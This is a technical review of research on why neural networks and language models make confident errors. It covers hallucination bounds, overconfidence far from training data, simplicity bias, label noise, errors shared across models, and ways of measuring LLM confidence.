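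The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Arithmetic breaks that assumption, which is why the calculator appears to be a counterexample when it produces a sum that nobody has written down. The disagreement is partly about which facts the theorem covers. Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2024 framework does not define truth separately from the source of the text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

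They also found that one version of the original bound guarantees nothing for a large enough collection of training data, because it has a correction term that grows with the amount of data. Kalai and Vempala removed this term by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. Das and Srivastava removed it without that assumption, but their bound is much weaker in terms of the share of missing facts.

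Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts are rarely completely arbitrary. Someone who eats at the same café every day is predictable, and a model that learns such habits may hallucinate less than the theorem suggests. Real documents also contain several related facts, which might lower the minimum error rate further.

The theorem explains why a model is wrong but not why it is sure, which is its most important limit for understanding confident errors. In the town example, the calibrated model fluently states a specific date as an unknown person's birthday, but its confidence in that date is only 0.27%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain, but the disagreement suggests that the model did not give any one date a probability close to 100%.

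## Experiments on unfamiliar and look-alike data

The proofs about language models do not settle what happens when an input is unlike the training data. For image classifiers, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of some answer once an input is far enough from the training data.

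### Following one input away from the data

The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, every logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula for the logits.

Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The image moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it later, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one region for good. From then on, the logit of class k is:

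f_k(αx) = α × s_k + a_k

The slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α, so confidence approaches 100%. In an invented example, the logits are 0.5α + 1 for dog, 0.2α + 3 for cat and −0.1α + 2 for frog:

| α | Dog | Cat | Frog | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | Cat, 69% |
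| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | Dog, 73% |
| 30 | 16 | 9 | −1 | Dog, 99.9% |

The theorem does not cover regions where the linear formulas for two classes differ only in the constant, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not help, because at a higher temperature the input just has to move further to reach the same confidence. The argument does not depend on the number of layers or units, so the theorem applies to both small and large ReLU networks.

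A radial basis function network, by contrast, computes each logit as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions are all close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the network spreads its probability almost evenly. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and they call finding neural networks with the same guarantee an important open problem.

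They also tested the theorem by scaling up random noise until trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Pixel values have an upper limit, so these scaled inputs are no longer images, and the theorem does not directly cover photographs. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these inputs.

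### Photographs from other datasets

The effect is weaker on real photographs of unfamiliar things. Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured its average confidence on images from outside that dataset. They then retrained it in two ways. In the first, they made half of each training batch smoothed noise and penalized the network for any confidence on it. In the second, they also searched near each noise image for the version that made the network most confident and applied the penalty to that version.

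| Images | Normal training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

The normally trained network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above the 10% that an even spread over ten classes would give. The penalty corrected the overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, with almost no change in the error rate on CIFAR-10. It did not reduce overconfidence on photographs that resemble the training data more closely. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that outside examples help most when they are close to the training data.

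Confident mistakes on the most extreme inputs are the easiest to correct, because a researcher can generate as many of these inputs as needed. Unfamiliar photographs in a familiar style are harder to anticipate, and a deployed classifier is more likely to receive them.

### New breeds, species and ages

The images in that test had no correct label on the network's list, so they reveal nothing about accuracy. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), studied pictures that do have a correct label but come from a group missing from the training data. They used a ResNet-18 in each of these tasks:

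- A gender classifier learned from faces aged 18 to 59 and took its test on younger and older people.
- A classifier of cats and dogs learned from 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and the test added 5 new dog breeds and 3 new cat breeds.
- An animal classifier learned to tell mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians apart from half of the ImageNet classes in each group, and the test used the other half.

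The table shows the results for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The last two columns give the ECE on unfamiliar pictures with temperature scaling alone and with temperature scaling combined with an ensemble of ten networks.

| Task | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | With temperature scaling | With ensemble and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
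| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Animal group | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The gender classifier's average confidence fell only from about 98.5% on faces of familiar ages to 96.2% on faces of unfamiliar ages, while its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 85.3%. Among answers given with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for the unfamiliar ages.

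In a fourth task, the unfamiliar pictures showed the same 20 kinds of object as the training data, and both collections came from Flickr. ECE was 0.010 on the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 0.005 on familiar ones. A change of collection alone therefore harmed calibration much less than a new breed or age group did.

The remedies improved confidence estimates much more than answers. Even the ensembles reduced the error rate on unfamiliar pictures by less than a tenth in all three tasks. Li and Hoiem chose each temperature on held-out familiar pictures, which made it too low for unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature for pictures that a separate detector scored as novel did not help, probably because the held-out pictures contained too little novelty to set the adjustment. When the researchers used some unfamiliar faces for tuning, the method had a lower loss than the ensemble.

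The study included no comparison network trained on the missing groups, so some of the extra errors might have occurred even with those groups in the training data, for example because a child's gender is harder to see in a photograph than an adult's.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured calibration on several other datasets with missing subclasses. On BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet pictures into 13 broad categories, ECE rose from 0.03 on familiar subclasses to 0.22 on new ones for a convolutional network, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for a vision transformer. But on pictures from wildlife cameras, the convolutional network's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.11, so missing subclasses do not always make calibration worse.

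Confidence remains somewhat useful for spotting errors on new subclasses. With the convolutional network on BREEDS, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 94% of the time on familiar subclasses and 78% on new ones. Jaeger and colleagues compared plain confidence with various scores that other researchers had designed to detect errors, and none beat it across a realistic range of tests.

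They also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, which leaves those answers tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding alone lowered the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 95% to 86%.

### What the most confident errors look like

Jaeger and colleagues also examined the three most confident errors that a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 made in each kind of test. On familiar pictures, the classifier confused closely related categories. On pictures of classes absent from the training data, it picked the most similar class it had been trained on. This suggests that resemblance matters, but three pictures per test are too few to show what share of confident errors it explains.

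Calling two classes similar also leaves it unclear whether a picture is ambiguous, has the wrong label, or shows a clear difference that the network never learned.

The artificially corrupted pictures that the networks misclassified most confidently were hard even for people to classify. Their ambiguity makes the errors understandable, but it should also have lowered the networks' confidence.

In *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained five network designs on 5,000 pictures from each of several datasets until the networks made no training errors. They then added random changes of increasing size to each training picture. The average probability the networks gave the original label stayed close to 1 until the change reached 20–30% of the distance to the nearest training picture from another class. The same happened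 on CIFAR-10 even with random labels.

Every training picture thus sits inside a zone where the network is nearly certain of its answer. If a new photograph of a Norfolk terrier falls into the zone around a Norwich terrier, the network will confidently mislabel it. The experiment does not show how often this happens, because it used randomly altered copies of training pictures, and a photograph of another dog may well be further from the training picture than those copies are. Mixup, a method that trains the network on blends of two pictures with their labels blended in the same proportions, prevented these zones from forming.

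Chidambaram and Ge also proved that temperature scaling cannot repair such a network for many kinds of data with overlapping classes. When there are many classes and examples, its probabilities are no closer to the true ones than a random classifier's, even at the best possible temperature. This may be because the network does not single out the look-alike class. In their experiments, the wrong classes all had logits near zero. Lowering "Norwich" from 99% to 50% would therefore spread the other 50% over all the remaining classes, although nearly all of it belongs to "Norfolk". The proof concerns the full set of probabilities, so the network's confidence in its chosen answer could still be well calibrated.

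Some of the confident errors that Jaeger and colleagues found came from wrong or incomplete labels rather than real mistakes by the model. Several CIFAR-100 pictures showed both a fish and a person, so either answer would have been valid. For BREEDS, the researchers ranked pictures by an entropy-based score instead of confidence and found similar ambiguity in pictures of a bird in front of a monitor, a vehicle behind a fence and a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho.

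A few wrong test labels can distort the count of confident errors. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers at 99.9% confidence and all of them are correct, but 10 of the test labels are wrong. The network will appear to have made 10 errors, when we would expect about one at that confidence.

Wrong labels in the training data, by contrast, can cause errors while making the network less confident. In *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) gave random labels to 30% of the training pictures in half of the CIFAR-100 classes. On correctly labelled test pictures from those classes, accuracy was 68.9% and average confidence was 62.7%, so the network was underconfident. On the untouched classes, accuracy was 76.8% and average confidence was 78.1%.

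The effect of label noise on confidence depends on when training stops. With label noise in all classes, the network did best on held-out pictures after 61 passes through the data, compared with 172 for clean labels. At that point, it had not yet fitted all its noisy training labels. Zhao and colleagues expect that a network trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels would also become fully confident.

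**Visible differences that the network did not learn.** Jaeger and colleagues suspected that a BREEDS classifier had relied on knitting patterns when it confused garments with accessories. A person can see the difference between a jumper and a scarf, so this error comes from what the network learned. Inspecting a few pictures can only suggest which feature a network relied on; to establish which one it was, researchers have to control the features.

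### Networks that use only the simplest feature

For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they knew every useful feature. Their study is the closest there is to a controlled test of the claim that networks fail to extract general features, which Lee and colleagues illustrated with the red apple.

Each artificial example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. The first number was a simple feature, positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The other 49 were complex features. The two classes alternated in five bands along each one, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to identify the class every time.

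After training, the researchers scrambled one set of features by swapping in values from other examples, so those features were no longer related to the class. They then measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second dataset, the simplest feature had five bands and the rest had seven. Each image in a third dataset combined two pictures, either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck.

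| Simplest feature | Other features | Score with the simplest scrambled | Score with the others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 49 with five bands | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five bands | 49 with seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others did not noticeably change the logits. On the joined pictures, four standard designs, including ResNet-50, ignored the vehicles, although a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

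This also bears on why a network is confident. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simplest feature, the logits kept their usual sizes but no longer matched the classes, so about half of the answers were wrong, with the same high confidence as before. Training had stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99% for the correct class. In the artificial data, 49 intact features contradicted each wrong answer, but the network did not use them. The researchers argue that a network should be highly confident only if all its useful features agree.

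Limited capacity cannot explain why the networks relied on the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Even a larger network, with 2,000 hidden units, still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones. Changing the activation function, the training algorithm, the weight decay or the scale of the random starting values made no difference. The networks relied less on the simple feature only when training started from a network that already used the complex ones.

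Simplicity bias can cause errors on familiar inputs too. In another experiment, the researchers made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time. The 49 complex features, now with seven bands, remained perfectly predictive. With the best of 180 combinations of training settings, networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Tripling the width did not bring the networks any closer to the 100% they could reach without the simple feature.

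Ensembles helped only when the features were equally simple. With 50 five-band features and too few examples, a single network was right about 75% of the time. Networks with different random starts learned different features, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 points. When the data combined complex features with a simpler but noisier one, every network relied on the simpler one, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

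These results point to a learning limit in the training procedure. The data contained the better features and the networks could represent them, but training led them to rely on the simplest one. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. It is less certain how far the result extends to ordinary photographs, because real features are rarely so easy to separate, and the researchers only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. In photographs, a network may combine several simple features, such as colour and texture, and still neglect shape.

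### Fewer examples of the same classes

The artificial datasets had plenty of examples. Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite situation by leaving half of the CIFAR-100 classes with about 50 training pictures each instead of 500. One network learned from all 100 classes, so its capacity was the same for both halves:

| True class of the test picture | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
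|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 training pictures | 84.1% | 90.9% | 6.8 points |
| About 50 training pictures | 39.6% | 72.8% | 33.2 points |

Accuracy was 44.5 points lower for the rare classes, but confidence was only 18.1 points lower. These figures group pictures by their true class, so the high confidence on a picture from a rare class may often have been confidence in a common class that looked similar. Reducing all 100 classes together also lowered accuracy and increased overconfidence.

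Zhao and colleagues explain this with a theorem about linear classifiers. They construct a problem in which some features are rare, and train one classifier on n examples and another on 30n. Both end up almost certain about every possible input. The classifier trained on 30n examples is always right, while the other has an error rate of at least 1/(20n) because it has probably missed a rare feature. In this construction, the shortage of data causes the errors, and training to a very low loss causes the confidence.

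In an experiment that kept only 5% of the pictures in half of the classes, temperature scaling with a single temperature for all classes improved calibration for the common classes but worsened it for the rare ones. Choosing a separate temperature for each predicted class improved calibration for both groups.

Scarce data and unfamiliar inputs are hard to separate in these experiments. A class with 50 training pictures covers fewer poses and backgrounds than one with 500, so a new picture is more likely to be unlike all of them. Li and Hoiem removed entire breeds and age groups from training, so their results can't separate the two causes. Hein and colleagues' scaling experiment isolates distance, because it moves one input away from the training data while the network and that data stay the same. Those inputs have no correct answer, however, so the experiment explains high confidence but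 not wrong answers.

The effect of similarity between classes is even harder to isolate. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training pictures in every class, so differences in class size do not explain the confident confusions that Jaeger and colleagues found on familiar pictures. But telling two similar classes apart may still take more examples than telling a fish from a truck. A proper test would add training pictures to pairs of similar classes and record how errors and confidence change.

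## Whether different networks make the same mistakes

If a network repeats a mistake after retraining from another random start, and a stronger network makes the same mistake, the cause is probably something the networks share, such as their training data, the labels or the way networks learn. Switching to a stronger network is the less decisive test, because that network may still lack the capacity it needs.

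### Two networks with the same design

Inoue trained two GoogLeNets on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used during training. He sorted 50,000 test pictures by the first network's confidence and split them into ten groups of 5,000. In the most confident group, the first network misclassified 43 pictures, and the second gave the same wrong answer on all 43. In the next most confident group, the two networks gave different answers on only 3 of the 139 pictures that the first had misclassified.

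In the most confident group as a whole, the networks disagreed on 2 pictures, and the first network was right about both. The second network therefore made all of the first's errors plus these 2, for a total of 45. If each network's errors had fallen on random pictures, the two would have shared fewer than one error on average. Random variation between training runs therefore explains almost none of these confident errors.

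The networks had the same training pictures, labels, design and size, so any of these could explain the mistakes they share. Wrong test labels could also explain them, since both networks would be marked wrong for naming the object correctly. Inoue does not report checking the labels of the 43 pictures. They make up less than 1% of their group, so even a low rate of labelling mistakes could account for many of them.

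Averaging the two networks' probabilities reduced errors only on less confident predictions. Even in the sixth group, where the first network was wrong 29.6% of the time, averaging did not help. Inoue found similar patterns with AlexNet, an older design, and with ResNet-50.

He used this finding to save computation. Averaging 20 predictions per picture, from two networks and ten crops, reduced the error rate on ImageNet from 31.72% to 28.04%. A procedure that stopped as soon as one answer was clearly ahead had an error rate of 28.12% and used an average of 5.36 predictions per picture.

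### Adding a more accurate network

Inoue also paired AlexNet with the more accurate GoogLeNet. Averaging the two networks' predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on the fifth of pictures where AlexNet was most confident. On the next fifth, adding GoogLeNet reduced the error rate, whereas adding a second AlexNet had not. A better network could therefore correct some of AlexNet's fairly confident errors, but apparently few of its most confident ones.

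Averaging is an imperfect test of whether two networks share an error, because a very confident wrong network can outweigh one that is right, as the dog specialist did with the frog picture. Inoue adds that GoogLeNet did not classify the most confident fifth better than AlexNet, which makes shared errors more likely, but he does not count how many mistakes the two shared. The comparison also doesn't isolate capacity, since GoogLeNet has more layers than AlexNet but far fewer parameters.

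*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compares pairs of ImageNet classifiers that were trained differently. The differences ranged from the random starting weights to the dataset. The more the training differed, the more often only one of the two classified a picture correctly. Networks therefore share some errors because they share data and training methods. The comparison covers all errors, not just confident ones.

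### A region that the network missed

Inoue explains this in terms of the boundaries between classes. Near a boundary that a network has learned, its confidence is low and small random differences between runs can change the answer, so averaging the predictions of several networks helps. But a network may miss a boundary altogether because it is not expressive enough or had too little training data in that region. It then assigns the whole region to the wrong class with high confidence, and another network trained the same way will probably do the same.

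He illustrated this with a toy problem. Each input is a point (x, y), with both numbers between 0 and 1. Class A consists of two areas:

- a small square in one corner, where x and y are both at most 0.2
- a larger area, where x and y are both at least 0.4 and their sum is at least 1.2

All other points belong to class B. The networks had one hidden layer and learned from 1,000 random points. The small square covers 4% of the total area, so it would have contained about 40 of those points.

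With 10 hidden units, the network wrongly labelled the small square B with almost 100% confidence. Retraining with different random numbers did not correct this. But the edge of the larger area moved from run to run, so averaging the runs could reduce the errors there. With 100 hidden units, the network learned the small square as well.

Every 10-unit network made the same confident mistake even though the training set had enough examples, and a larger network avoided it. This suggests that shared errors can come from limited capacity rather than from the data. Inoue's two GoogLeNets might likewise have shared 43 errors because both were too small.

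But the toy example does not show a shortage of capacity in the strict sense, because five hidden units are enough to represent the rule. Each unit has to switch on sharply when one of these conditions holds: x > 0.2, y > 0.2, x ≥ 0.4, y ≥ 0.4 and x + y ≥ 1.2. The output unit can then compute:

score = 1 − 13 × (how many of the first two conditions hold) + 10 × (how many of the last three hold)

In the small square, no condition holds and the score is 1. In the larger area, all five hold and the score is 1 − 26 + 30 = 5. Everywhere else the score is −2 or lower, so a positive score identifies class A.

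The 10-unit network could thus have represented the rule, but it did not learn it in training. By the definition used here, that is a learning limit, even though a larger network overcame it. Retraining and enlarging a network cannot show whether the original network lacked capacity or whether the training procedure works only when a network has more units than it needs to represent the rule.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

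In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of many language models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
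| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, compared with four on HELM. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. In the researchers' statistical model for HELM, agreement is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

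Some models from different companies may be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Their measure starts from the chance that two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

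observed agreement = average over questions of the sum over options o of p₁(o) × p₂(o)

If two models both assign 99% probability to the same wrong option, the question contributes at least 0.98. If both assign 40% to that option and 20% to each of three other options, the question contributes only 0.28. The measure then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same average probability on the correct answer, and rescales the result to have a maximum of 1.

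Across 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The score also counts agreement on correct answers, so it does not measure confident errors alone.

If most mistakes came from too little capacity, stronger models should make fewer of them, and they do. But the mistakes they still make are more alike across models, which suggests a different cause, perhaps in the training text or in the questions themselves.

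### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models without internet access. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the researchers attribute to shared misconceptions. They do not give a chance level for this figure. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree one third of the time.

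The most common answer among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Lee and colleagues' ensembles of specialist models had a similar gap between oracle error, which counts only the questions every model gets wrong, and top-1 error, but the 15 models here are generalists that tend to get the same questions wrong.

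The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If models of that accuracy made their errors independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, which shows that the models' errors are concentrated on the same questions. The vote also did worse than the best model, but that alone does not show shared errors, because the vote included much weaker models.

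Yet most of these questions were answerable. There were only 5 that all 15 models got wrong, and another 205 that some models got right and others got wrong. The strongest models gave similar answers even when they came from different companies. Many of the shared errors therefore disappeared in a stronger model. This is consistent with the weaker models lacking capacity, but the stronger ones may also have learned from more or better legal text.

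The hardest questions were hard for several reasons. Two of the ten hardest referred to an official resolution that the models had not been given. One depended on a court ruling that was too recent to be in their training data, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A larger network would not solve any of these problems.

### Tempting options, hard questions and wrong answer keys

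Two models can agree more than one third of the time when both are wrong without sharing a flaw, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one option gets 80% of wrong answers and the other two get 10% each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

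Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards. For every option of every question, they estimated how likely a model of a given ability was to judge it correctly:

probability of judging the option correctly = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the option is, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. This adjustment removed much of the excess agreement, and for some pairs the excess became slightly negative.

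However, the adjustment can hide a real connection. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared unrelated, because the formula attributed their shared failures to difficult questions. As the researchers added models from other companies, the similarity reappeared. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. Among the Hugging Face models, they concluded that some shared structure remains, since the models' clusters matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in different subjects.

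Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty a minor factor, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The two analyses define difficulty differently, which may partly explain why they disagree.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for tempting options in another way. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted models in general. After this adjustment, agreement still exceeded chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. The chance level uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions that both models fail can still raise the score.

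The dispute over whether to call these mistakes difficulty or shared error matters more for whether one model can check another than for what causes the mistakes. If every model chooses the same wrong answer, the random start of one training run is an unlikely cause. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar text, or they may all lack the ability to work out the right answer. None of these studies trained models on different text to distinguish between these explanations.

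Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, because they can make agreement rise with accuracy even if the models share no mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key. If two strong models answer all 20 correctly, they appear to make the same 20 mistakes. If each is marked wrong on 50 questions in total, the faulty keys account for 40% of its errors. For two weak models marked wrong on 500 questions each, the faulty keys account for at most 4%.

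### Agreement on confident errors

Most of these comparisons do not measure confidence, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) estimates it by asking a model the same question many times. If a model gives the same answer in 45 of 50 attempts, its probability of giving that answer is about 90%.

Fifty-three participants in a graduate course tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. These results come from repeated use of one trained model, so they rule out accidents of sampling or wording as the cause of the errors, but not accidents of training.

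Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of the questions:

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance level accounts for each model's preference for particular option letters. On the wrong answers the models shared, average confidence was 84–93% for GPT-4.1 and 70–87% for the Claude models. Models from different companies can therefore make the same confident errors, but the samples are small, and the result for Opus could plausibly be due to chance.

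When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same most common answer on only 56% of the questions, so some of its consistency came from the options' position rather than their content. A few questions also seemed to have ambiguous or wrong answer keys.

How often a model repeats a mistake also depends on how it produces its answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when reasoning was on. So a model's errors can become more consistent without any change in its capacity or training data.

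Different models appear to share fewer mistakes on questions without answer options. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied trivia and science questions that models answered in their own words. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

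About nine in ten of Qwen's consistent errors were not consistent errors for Llama. That is far less overlap than in the multiple-choice studies, partly because models have many more ways to be wrong when they write their own answers. The definition of a consistent error is also strict, since a single different sample from Llama excludes a question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) relies on such differences between models, using a second model to flag the first model's confident but wrong answers.

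Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Extra capacity alone therefore did not reduce self-consistent errors, though models of different sizes may have failed different questions. In the comparison between Qwen and Llama, the models differed in both size and training, so it is unclear which difference removed most of Qwen's self-consistent errors.

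## Measurements of large language models

Tan and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly, and found that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones. Other researchers read confidence from a model's output probabilities, ask the model to state it, or look at whether the model answers at all. Findings about size, reasoning and training depend partly on which measure researchers use.

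### Three measures of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to the chosen letter. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure because many wordings make the same claim, so researchers often ask the same question repeatedly, as Ding did, and use the share of attempts that give the most common answer. This also works for commercial models whose developers do not reveal the probabilities.

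Output probabilities can mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends by naming option C, the model will give C a probability close to 100%, however doubtful the earlier steps were. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they compared output probabilities with accuracy. Repeated sampling avoids it because each attempt includes new reasoning.

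Results for one measure of a model's confidence do not carry over to another. When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is generated text, so training can change it without changing the answer. In the three models for which Michael and colleagues had both measures, output probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly worse calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that answer questions about medical images, agreement between repeated answers was better calibrated than stated confidence.

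Many users never see a model's confidence as a number, only whether it answers or says that it doesn't know. This depends on both the model's confidence and the threshold for answering. Abstention rates alone therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with a low threshold might answer every question, including those where its confidence is 30%, while an overconfident model might abstain often because its threshold is very high.

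### Larger models

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models from three families on questions about X-rays and other scans. They measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points |
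| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 points |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 points |
| InternVL3 | 38 billion | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7 billion | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34 billion | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 points |

The table contains five moves from one model to the next larger one in its family. The researchers checked each move on three sets of questions, which gave 15 comparisons. Calibration improved in 8 and worsened in 7. ECE, computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin, rose by 0.012 on average. The 15 comparisons are not fully independent, because each move appears in three of them.

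Size looks much more helpful in Shen (2026), *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. One test, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, offers common misconceptions as wrong answers. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family:

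| Parameters | Accuracy, science | ECE, science | Accuracy, misconceptions | ECE, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

Stated confidence hardly changed with model size. Its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. The largest model was less well calibrated on the misconceptions because it got more of them wrong.

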